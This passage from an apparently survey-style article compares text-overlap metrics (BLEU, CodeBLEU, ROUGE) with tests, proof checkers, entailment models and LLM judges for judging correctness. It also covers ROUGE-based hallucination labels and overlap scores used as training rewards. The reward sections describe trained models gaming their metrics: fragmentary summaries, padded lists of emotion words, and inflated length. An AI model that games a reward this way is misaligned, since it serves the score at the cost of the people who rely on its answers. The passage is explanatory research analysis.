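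Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU agreed better with programmers' ratings than BLEU did, but later results have been less favourable. In the MATCH comparison, CodeBLEU was slightly better than BLEU but worse than ROUGE-L in every language. Evtikhiev and colleagues compared many pairs of models, and made most of the models by swapping some of a real model's answers for better or worse ones. On the short Python solutions, CodeBLEU disagreed with the programmers on 16.5% of the pairs, BLEU on 18.0% and ROUGE-L on 10.7%. On longer programs that implement cards from the game Hearthstone, CodeBLEU was wrong on 62.5% of the pairs, the worst result of the six metrics. The Hearthstone figure is less reliable because all the pairs came from two real models of similar quality.

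Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU: A Semantic Evaluation Method for Code Translation*, tested the scores on decompiling, which means turning low-level machine instructions back into higher-level code. They generated 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum, a number that depends on the values the program produces as it runs. They compiled the programs, had a language model from Meta decompile the result, and then compiled and ran the model's output. They counted a translation as correct if its checksum matched the original program's. They calculated the overlap scores by comparing the original instructions with the recompiled ones.

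| Original program | Score | Average, correct | Average, incorrect | Pearson's r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not optimized | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Not optimized | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Optimized for speed | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Optimized for speed | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Neither score was useful for programs the compiler had not optimized. CodeBLEU did better on the optimized ones, but its correlation of 0.35 is still weak. Random programs differ from the code people write, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary software. The test otherwise favors overlap scores, because the reference is the program the model was translating.

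Averaging scores makes CodeBLEU look better, as it does with BLEU in translation. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 problems that require concurrent Java programs, in which several threads run at once. It used only the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU. Each model's published average score correlates at 0.72 with the share of its programs that passed the checks. But much of that correlation comes from the four best models, which also had the four highest CodeBLEU scores. Without them, it falls to 0.45.

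Models with nearly identical CodeBLEU scores can differ widely in how many problems they solve. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.531 and solved 3.5% of the problems, while Phi-4 scored 0.532 and solved 33.9%. For individual programs, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and some incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones.

According to the survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), BLEU and CodeBLEU are "increasingly marginalized in code generation research" and pass@k is the standard measure. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) still reports CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L to describe how closely a program resembles the reference, but relies on pass@k for correctness.

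### What tests and model checkers miss

Tests check only the inputs they include. In concurrent programs, the result can also depend on which thread runs first, so a program may pass a test a hundred times and then fail it. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model checker, which systematically explores the possible orders in which the threads can run, up to a set limit. It looks for faults such as deadlocks, where threads wait for each other forever.

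Even this did not guarantee a correct program. The researchers inspected 115 of the programs that had passed and found that 92% were correct, but nine did not do what the problem asked. In one, the threads were supposed to share an object, but each thread created its own. The threads never interacted, so the model checker found no fault.

Tests can also be too strict. Evtikhiev and colleagues point out that when two programs fail every test, one may need only a small correction while the other is useless. A programmer who plans to edit the code would care about that difference, and a similarity score may help detect it. This supports using overlap to estimate the amount of editing needed, but not to judge correctness.

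### Proof checkers and formal statements

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its proof checker verifies every step. If Lean accepts a proof that uses no extra axioms or placeholders, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the statement. The wording of the proof doesn't matter. Lean would accept formal versions of both the induction proof and the pairing proof, and it would reject the induction proof without its first step.

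Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Someone has to translate the original question into Lean, and researchers have sometimes scored these translations with BLEU. A translation can be wrong because of a small detail. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. The rule "a − b + b = a" therefore needs the condition that b is at most a. The reference in this table includes that condition, and the BLEU scores count each symbol and bracket as a word.

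| Formal statement | Same meaning as the reference? | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : a − b + b = a | Reference | 1 |
| (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a − b + b = a | No, and false | 0.79 |
| (x y : ℕ) (h : y ≤ x) : x − y + y = x | Yes | 0.28 |

The second statement reverses the condition, which makes it false. The third only renames the variables, which leaves the logic unchanged, but it scores 51 points lower than the false one.

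A simpler check is whether a statement type-checks, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed. All three statements in the table type-check, including the false one. *ProofNet* (2023), a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, found that many of the models' translations that type-checked were still wrong.

A false statement in the table would do no lasting harm, because nobody could prove it. A translation with contradictory conditions, such as "b < a" and "a < b", is more dangerous. Lean would accept a proof of it, because anything follows from a contradiction, but the proof would not answer the original question. A proof checker can therefore determine whether the reasoning is valid, but a person still has to read the statement to check that it matches the original question.

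### Step-by-step explanations

Most explanations are in ordinary language, so researchers can't run them or submit them to a proof checker. *ROSCOE* (2022), by Golovneva and colleagues, introduced metrics for such explanations that work on individual steps instead of n-grams. Some use a neural network to compare the meaning of each step with the question. Others use an entailment model to estimate how likely a step is to contradict the question or an earlier step. To test the metrics, Golovneva and colleagues damaged correct explanations, for example by shuffling the steps or negating one of them, and collected human ratings of explanations written by models. The new metrics agreed with these ratings better than general text metrics did, including ROUGE.

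Looking for contradictions is an improvement on counting words, but a step can be invalid without contradicting anything. In "12 is even, so it is divisible by 4", both claims are true and consistent with each other, but the inference is invalid because 10 is even and not divisible by 4. *ReCEval* (2023), by Prasad and colleagues, comes closer to measuring validity because it estimates whether each step follows from the information before it. It also checks whether the step adds anything new. Such metrics depend on how well the underlying models recognise valid inferences, so they can make mistakes that a proof checker would not.

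### Reviews of code and of papers

When programmers change shared software, a colleague usually reviews the change and comments on any problems. A good comment involves technical reasoning because it identifies a fault and implies a reason for changing the code. In *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) graded 5,164 comments written by four automatic tools from 1 to 5, based on how well each matched a human reviewer's comment on the same code. These grades correlated only weakly with BLEU (Spearman's ρ = 0.22) and ROUGE (ρ = 0.25).

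| Grade | Meaning | Median BLEU (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unrelated to the reference | 1.9 |
| 2 | Loosely related | 5.1 |
| 3 | Makes some of the same points | 7.0 |
| 4 | Equivalent in different words | 8.6 |

Median BLEU scores rise with the grade, but the ranges overlap almost completely. Comments with a grade of 1 had BLEU scores as high as 70.7. The comment that scored 70.7 was "stringbuilder?", where the reviewer had written "swallow?", a question about code that catches an error and ignores it. The two comments share only the question mark. "Unnecessary call to super" makes the same point as the reviewer's "We don't need super here" and received a 4, but its BLEU score was 17.5.

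About 91% of the comments in the study received the lowest grade, and these ties lower any metric's correlation, as they did with the answers about plants. The graders also compared each comment only with the reference, not with the code, so a comment that identified a different, real bug would have received a 1. The study therefore shows that BLEU is a poor measure of whether two comments mean the same thing, but it doesn't show how well BLEU tracks whether a comment is correct. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) add in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* that BLEU doesn't measure whether a comment is attached to the right line of code.

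Suppose a scientific peer reviewer writes "The experiments are convincing and the proof of the main theorem is correct, so I recommend acceptance." A model writes "The experiments are unconvincing and the proof of the main theorem is incorrect, so I recommend rejection." Only three of the 17 words differ, and the model's review scores 0.57 on BLEU and 0.82 on ROUGE-L. A second model writes "Accept: the theory holds up and the empirical results persuaded me," which agrees with the reviewer on every point but scores 0 on BLEU and 0.21 on ROUGE-L.

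Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, with evidence from real reviews. They compared reviews by five models with reviews by people and asked annotators which they preferred.

| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Share of comparisons won against human reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.008 | 0.124 | 90% |
| InternReviewer | 0.012 | 0.135 | 85% |
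| Qwen3-30B | 0.018 | 0.140 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.010 | 0.094 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.011 | 0.096 | 25% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest BLEU-4 score but won the most comparisons. The share of wins correlated at 0.23 with BLEU-4 and 0.89 with ROUGE-L, and ROUGE-L separated the three preferred models from the other two. Su and colleagues conclude that overlap scores are unsuited to the task, but their results support this better for BLEU-4 than for ROUGE-L.

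Neither correlation means much with only five models. Every win rate in the study is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each model was in only about 20 comparisons. The annotators also judged overall quality, so a model could have won with well-written reviews whose criticisms were mistaken. To test whether ROUGE-L tracks valid criticism, experts would need to check each objection against the paper under review.

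## What goes wrong when an overlap score is used as a label or a training reward?

Someone who reads an overlap score as a rough estimate can allow for its errors, but this is no longer possible once researchers turn the score into a right-or-wrong label or train a model to maximize it.

Such labels are common in research on hallucination detection, which tries to spot fluent but false answers from language models. Testing a detector takes thousands of answers already labeled right or wrong, and paying people to check them is expensive. Many researchers therefore compute the ROUGE-L F1 between each answer and a reference, and count the answer as correct if the score reaches 0.3.

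### What a cut-off of 0.3 lets through

Suppose the reference has r words and a correct answer of c words contains all of them in the right order. The longest common subsequence is then r words long, so recall is 1, precision is r/c, and:

F1 = 2r ÷ (c + r)

The score reaches 0.3 only if c is at most 1.7r/0.3, or about 5.7r, so a correct answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference counts as a hallucination, regardless of the content of the extra words.

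| Words in the reference | Longest correct answer that can pass |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 words |
| 2 | 11 words |
| 3 | 17 words |
| 10 | 56 words |

References for factual questions are often a single name, number or date, so the limit on answer length is low. If the reference is "tungsten", the answer "The metal with the highest melting point is tungsten" has nine words, so it scores 2/10, or 0.2, and fails.

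Short wrong answers pass more easily. "24 March 1998" scores 0.67 against the reference "24 March 1989" and passes. Even "3 March 1975" passes with 0.33 because the month matches. "Anything but tungsten" scores 0.5 against "tungsten".

Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because any value low enough to accept the correct sentence about tungsten also accepts the wrong date. Using recall instead of F1 would remove the penalty for length, but the wrong date would still score 0.67, and an answer that listed iron, copper and tungsten would score 1.0.

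### Checking the labels against people

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much damage such labels do. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from the collections NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer questions). The prompts asked for the briefest possible answer. In half of the runs, the prompts also included five sample questions with answers such as "Paris".

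The team labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with the 0.3 cut-off and once using an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer with the reference and marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. In the table, precision is the share of answers labeled as hallucinations that people also judged wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that were labeled as hallucinations.

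| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| LLM judge | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The paper doesn't define "agreement", but its numbers are consistent with kappa and imply the following counts. People marked 70 of the 200 answers wrong, and each labelling method flagged 67 of those. The ROUGE rule also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers as hallucinations, while the judge flagged 24.

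Janiak and colleagues write that overlap metrics consistently reward fluent but incorrect answers. In their own sample, however, only three incorrect answers passed the ROUGE rule, while 100 correct ones failed it.

The researchers chose some of the 200 answers because ROUGE and the judge disagreed on them, so the precision of 0.40 is probably lower than it would be for ordinary answers. But disagreement was common in the full data too. The next table gives the share of answers that each label counted as correct.

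| Model and prompt | NQ-Open: ROUGE / judge | SQuAD: ROUGE / judge | TriviaQA: ROUGE / judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% / 39.0% | 5.8% / 25.3% | 29.0% / 64.8% |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% / 35.8% | 16.0% / 22.6% | 53.8% / 69.7% |
| Llama, no examples | 24.2% / 43.2% | 20.2% / 25.0% | 58.8% / 71.1% |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1% / 29.2% | 22.0% / 18.3% | 63.7% / 69.4% |

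When Mistral saw no sample answers, at least 31% of its answers to NQ-Open got opposite labels. The disagreement shrank when the models saw sample answers, probably because they then replied in a word or two, and it almost disappeared for Llama on NQ-Open. The ROUGE label therefore partly measured whether a model had picked up the expected format.

### Detectors that learned to measure length

A detector scores how likely each answer is to be a hallucination, and its AUROC measures how well those scores separate hallucinations from correct answers. If the labels are wrong, the AUROC is wrong too.

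Janiak and colleagues re-scored six detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's own words were according to that model. Semantic entropy samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Eigenscore compares the model's internal representations of several answers. The team had adapted eRank themselves, and it measures how varied the internal representations of an answer are. They also tried a baseline that looks only at the answer's length. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open without examples:

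| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

With ROUGE labels, counting words beats all six detectors. By the arithmetic above, the 0.3 rule is close to a rule about length when references are short, so a measure of length predicts the labels well. Eigenscore and eRank do well for the same reason, since their scores for Mistral's answers correlate with length at 0.89 and 0.80. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy moves from fourth among the six detectors to first.

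A researcher who had only the left-hand column would have pursued the wrong method. This nearly happened with eRank, which looked promising when the team first tested it with ROUGE labels. But it had no consistent relation to hallucination when they used the judge's labels, and they published it as a negative result.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage divides the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives a 31% drop. Neither percentage is ideal, because an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

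Some detectors scored higher for Llama when the labels changed. Averaged over the three collections, perplexity and semantic entropy each gained about 0.01, and length-normalised entropy gained 0.07. The inflation mostly affected the results for Mistral, the model whose accuracy the ROUGE rule understated most.

Length is also a real signal of error, since wrong answers did tend to be longer. Asking for a detailed answer instead of a brief one lowered accuracy from 70% to 60%. With five examples and the judge's labels, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, just behind semantic entropy at 0.732. Faulty labels explain why length scored 0.93, but length still does better than chance with better labels.

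In another test, the team repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which changes the length but none of the facts.

| Extra repetitions | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.919 |

The paper presents this table as evidence that repetition can manipulate ROUGE scores, but the numbers are a detector's AUROCs. The detector is probably perplexity, since the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's. ROUGE is used to label the answers the detector is tested on. "It is tungsten" scores 0.5 against the reference "tungsten" and is labeled correct. Repeated once, it has six words, scores 2/7 (0.29), and is labeled a hallucination. As repetition makes more correct answers too long to pass, the labels depend more on length, and a detector that is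 sensitive to length appears to improve.

ROUGE-L did better when the researchers dropped the cut-off and tested only whether higher-scoring answers were more often correct. On the full set of answers without examples, its AUROC against the judge's labels was 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore and 0.62 and 0.68 for BLEU. Plain BLEU is nearly useless here because a one-word reference contains no 2-grams to match. ROUGE-L therefore carries information about the correctness of short factual answers, and much of the error comes from applying one fixed cut-off to answers of very different lengths.

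### Why a reward is harder on a metric than a test

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. BLEU and ROUGE take so little compute that they can be calculated for every answer, which makes them tempting rewards.

A weak correlation alone doesn't make a score a harmful reward. Suppose a metric's scores and answer quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers still improves quality, on average by 0.3 times as much as picking the best one would.

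The calculation assumes that the correlation also holds among the highest scores. But researchers measure correlations on answers that weren't written to raise the score, and few of those answers score high for reasons unrelated to quality. Training on the score favors answers that do.

### Summaries trained to raise ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a model that summarises news articles. The first learned to predict each next word of a reference summary, the second was rewarded according to its ROUGE-L score, and the third combined both objectives. Five raters per summary scored 100 summaries from each version from 1 to 10, for readability and for how well they captured the article's important parts.

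| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the reference | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best ROUGE scores was the worst on both human ratings. One of its summaries is of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. It includes "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", although Lewis Hamilton was the one who beat Rosberg. The summary then trails off into fragments, some of them a single word. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 42 and 44 for the other two versions.

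All three summaries of that article contain false statements, so the example doesn't show that the ROUGE reward made the summaries less accurate. The human ratings don't show this either, because the raters didn't judge accuracy separately. The ROUGE reward clearly made the summaries less readable. The combined objective restored readability, presumably because predicting the reference's next word keeps the sentences grammatical. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

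Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested a gentler kind of optimisation than training on ROUGE. They generated several summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two summaries a person will prefer. As the number of candidates grew, people's preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than their preference for the summaries selected by reward models.

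ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When two summaries came from models that had only learned to imitate references, people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, which is chance. A likely reason is that these summaries were better than the references, and a score that measures closeness to a reference can't identify a summary that improves on it. After adjusting for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

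The reward models could also detect errors that hardly change the wording. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in reference summaries, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. Such a swap keeps nearly all the same words, so ROUGE-1 would barely change.

Like overlap scores, learned rewards can fail under heavy optimization. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model very hard against an earlier version of their reward model, people liked the summaries less and less, until higher rewards went with worse summaries.

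### Translation systems trained to raise BLEU

In translation, the damage was milder and easier to miss. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), researchers refined English–French models with a sentence-level BLEU reward after ordinary training. Raters then scored 500 translations from each version side by side, from 0 to 6.

| English–French translations | BLEU | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
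| Before the BLEU reward | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| After the BLEU reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Training with a BLEU reward raised the BLEU score by 0.8 points, but the human rating stayed the same. The researchers suggested that the sample or the gain might have been too small for raters to notice a difference, or that BLEU might not match what people value. Because of these doubts, they left the BLEU reward out of their experiments on Google's production data.

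Developers can also optimise for BLEU without using it as a reward, by keeping whichever design choices raise it. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) built two English–German systems from the same components. They tuned one to maximise BLEU against ordinary references and the other to maximise it against heavily reworded ones. Twenty linguists then compared the two systems' translations of 1,000 sentences.

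| | Tuned on ordinary references | Tuned on reworded references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, ordinary references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, reworded references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality (six-point scale) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have rejected the better system. Combining the predictions of four models, which was one of the differences between the two systems, added 2.5 points to BLEU on the test sentences but lowered the score against reworded references by 0.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours common, average phrasing, which ordinary references also tend to contain. Both systems were tuned on BLEU, so the experiment also shows that an overlap score can be a usable target if the references are good enough.

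Training a translation model on a reward other than BLEU can lower its BLEU score while its translations improve. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compared rewards based on BLEU and on BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings. The BLEU reward raised BLEU by less than one point in each of four language pairs. The BLEURT reward lowered it from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese–English. Crowd workers who compared the translations nevertheless found that less meaning was missing after BLEURT training. They saw no significant gain in fluency, and the results for adequacy were uneven.

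Translation researchers have since largely moved to such rewards. *RIVAL* (2025) calls BLEU a poor choice for fine-grained rewards because it misses subtle differences in meaning. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) uses rewards from COMET and LLM judges, and its models get lower BLEU scores than models that learned directly from reference translations. The researchers expected this and treat BLEU as a secondary measure.

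### Overlap rewards for open-ended answers

Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics because a program can check the final answer. Explanations are harder to check, so some researchers have gone back to comparing them with a reference.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained small Qwen models on requests for explanations and other long answers, using one of four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a general reward model that doesn't use a reference, or PrefBERT, a small network the team had trained on human ratings to compare an answer with a reference. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

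| Reward (3-billion-parameter model) | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Words per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained baseline) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

According to GPT-4, training on ROUGE-L made the model worse, but people probably saw no real difference. Their reported overall rating was slightly higher for the ROUGE-L model than for the baseline. However, the 150 prompts came in equal numbers from three sources, and averaging the published ratings for each source gives 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.27 for the baseline. GPT-4's ratings fell more for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. It gave 39% of that model's answers at least 4 out of 5 before ROUGE-L training and 9% afterwards, though people didn't rate that model.

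The ROUGE-L model often gave generic answers. For example, when asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, it defined each one instead. It also repeated itself more. Repeats made up 8.6% of its 2-grams, compared with 4.7% for the baseline. Its ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 over training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to teach the model much.

The training method probably made this worse. For each prompt, the model writes a group of four answers, and the strength of the push towards or away from each answer is:

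A = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the four ROUGE-L scores are 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.25. The average is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.019, so the last answer gets a push of (0.25 − 0.22) / 0.019 = 1.6. If the four answers were instead solutions to a mathematics problem and only one was right, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the right answer would get a push of 1.7. Training therefore reinforces an answer whose wording happens to score 0.03 above average almost as strongly as the only correct solution.

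Other rewards had different faults. Training with the general reward model produced very long outputs, which GPT-4 favored but people didn't. *RLAR* (2026) also reports that models trained on a GPT-5 judge's verdicts wrote answers 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules.

The best evidence in favour of overlap rewards comes from *BLEUBERI*, which used BLEU to train models to follow instructions. People judged the trained models' answers to be on par with those of models trained with a learned reward model, and the answers were more factually grounded than those of competing methods. These results may differ from Li's because *BLEUBERI* used references written by strong language models, so a small model that moved towards their wording probably picked up some of their facts. Many of Li's references were casual Reddit posts, and people rated models trained to imitate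 the references directly at 1.93, even lower than the ROUGE-L model.

Rewards that count matching words also encourage a model to list more words. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name the emotions in a recording and rewarded for matching a reference list. It began to produce long strings of emotion words, since each extra word was another chance of a match and synonyms were not penalized. The researchers added a length penalty. When the answer is longer than the reference, one version multiplies the reward by the reference's length divided by the answer's length. That stops the listing, but in a task with full-sentence answers it would halve the reward for a correct answer twice as long as the reference. The 0.3 cut-off has the same problem.

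Some developers use overlap as one part of a larger reward. *EAPO* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended questions, adds four scores: a check of the answer's format, ROUGE-L against the reference, a neural network's rating of how similar the two are in meaning, and an LLM judge's rating of the reasoning that precedes the answer. The ROUGE-L part counts characters instead of words, so small errors lower the score even less. Ignoring spaces, "24 March 1998" shares 10 of its 11 characters with "24 March 1989" in the right order, so it scores 0.91, compared with 0.67 when counting words. Most of any penalty for the wrong year must come from the other parts of the reward, and only the LLM judge checks whether the reasoning is valid.

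## What measures correctness better, and when is an overlap score enough?

If an answer is a program or a formal proof, running it or checking it mechanically measures correctness better than any text comparison. Most technical answers are prose, though, and the four main alternatives to overlap scores for prose are embedding similarity, entailment models, claim-by-claim scoring and LLM judges. A recent benchmark of Colombian law allows an unusually direct comparison of three of these methods, because the researchers applied them to the same answers and had a legal team check a sample.

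Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 language models without internet access. The models answered 305 questions by choosing one of four options and the other 737 in writing. The written questions ranged from naming the judge who drafted a ruling to analysing an invented case, and the researchers compared each answer with an expert's reference answer. These are the results for six of the models:

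| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | BERTScore | Answer correctness | Answer relevancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 0.712 | 0.447 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.728 | 0.707 | 0.359 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.340 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.662 | 0.699 | 0.352 | 0.754 |
| Command R | 0.577 | 0.705 | 0.329 | 0.797 |

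The last three columns are for the written answers. Answer correctness is a claim-by-claim score, and answer relevancy estimates how directly an answer addresses the question.

Manrique and colleagues also list BLEU and ROUGE among their metrics, but the paper reports no scores for either and does not compare them with the legal team's ratings. The benchmark therefore shows how well the alternatives work, but not how much better they are than overlap scores on the same answers.

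### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word in its context. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. BERTScore pairs each word of the candidate with the most similar word of the reference and averages these similarities to get a precision. It then pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the candidate to get a recall, and combines the two into an F1.

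Suppose the reference is "the valve is closed", and the similarity to "closed" is 0.90 for "shut" and 0.85 for "open". If the three shared words match perfectly, BERTScore is (3 + 0.90)/4 = 0.975 for "the valve is shut" and (3 + 0.85)/4 = 0.9625 for "the valve is open". BLEU and ROUGE would score the two candidates equally, so BERTScore does better, but it puts the right answer ahead by only about 0.01. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings tend to be similar. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of evaluation metrics, notes that embedding metrics handle paraphrases better than overlap scores but may not beat them when factual accuracy matters.

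In the Colombian benchmark, BERTScore ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717 across the 15 models, while multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. Qwen2.5 72B tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on BERTScore, although Qwen's accuracy was 23 points lower. The small differences in BERTScore still partly track answer correctness, with a Spearman's ρ of about 0.68 calculated from the published averages. But a ranking that depends on the third decimal place is fragile, and a user could not tell from a score of 0.71 whether the model was any good.

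Raw BERTScores are also high for unrelated texts. On the AskReddit questions described earlier, Krishnappa and colleagues found average F1 scores of 85.3 to 86.6 out of 100, only one to three points above the scores of answers paired with the wrong question. BERTScore's precision seemed to separate the five models better than the other metrics, and the largest gap was 0.63 standard deviations. However, the models' average answer length ranged from 12 to 33 words, and adjusting for length reduced that gap to 0.09.

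BERTScore also seems to improve on ROUGE-L only slightly, if at all, since it was barely ahead on the answers about plants and behind on the short factual answers.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose a reference states that a trade agreement took effect on 15 May 2012. The reference implies "it took effect in 2012", contradicts "it took effect in 2011" and is neutral about "Congress debated it for years". The wrong year changes the result from implication to contradiction but removes only a few of the matches that an overlap score counts.

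An entailment score depends on the order of the two texts. Testing whether the reference implies the answer shows whether the reference supports everything in the answer, and testing whether the answer implies the reference shows whether the answer is complete. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the first test but passes the second, so a single entailment score can be hard to interpret.

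*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) counts entailment models among the language-model evaluators, the group whose scores most often agreed best with people's. But entailment models vary widely, as the hotel highlights showed, and one that hasn't been tested on the task at hand may be a worse metric than plain word overlap.

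Technical text may be especially difficult for entailment models. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes a system that answered 47 scientific questions from supplied papers. The system filtered out passages that seemed irrelevant, then used an entailment model to delete citations whose passages did not entail their claims. The share of claims that the cited papers supported rose from 0.741 to 0.758, which was not statistically significant. Michaels and Johnson don't know whether the entailment model was too unreliable on scientific claims or whether deleting citations was the wrong remedy.

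### Scoring claim by claim

Another approach splits an answer into claims and checks each one. Older versions extracted facts as triples of subject, relation and object, which can miss complex or implicit information, according to Malin and colleagues. Current versions usually use a language model for both steps, as *KnowMT-Bench* did for its factual F1.

Manrique and colleagues used a similar score from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions. It counts the claims that the answer shares with the reference (TP), the claims that appear only in the answer (FP) and the claims that appear only in the reference (FN):

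F1 = TP ÷ (TP + ½ × (FP + FN))

Answer correctness = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × embedding similarity

Suppose a reference contains three facts and the embedding similarity is 0.7 for every answer.

| Answer | TP, FP, FN | F1 | Answer correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three facts and nothing else | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Two of the facts and one false claim | 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| The three facts and four other true claims | 3, 4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
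| On topic, but every claim false | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.18 |

In this example, a false claim lowers F1 by a third no matter how few words it changes, which is an improvement on BLEU. But the answer with a false claim still scores higher than the one that is entirely true and complete, because the formula counts true claims that aren't in the reference as errors.

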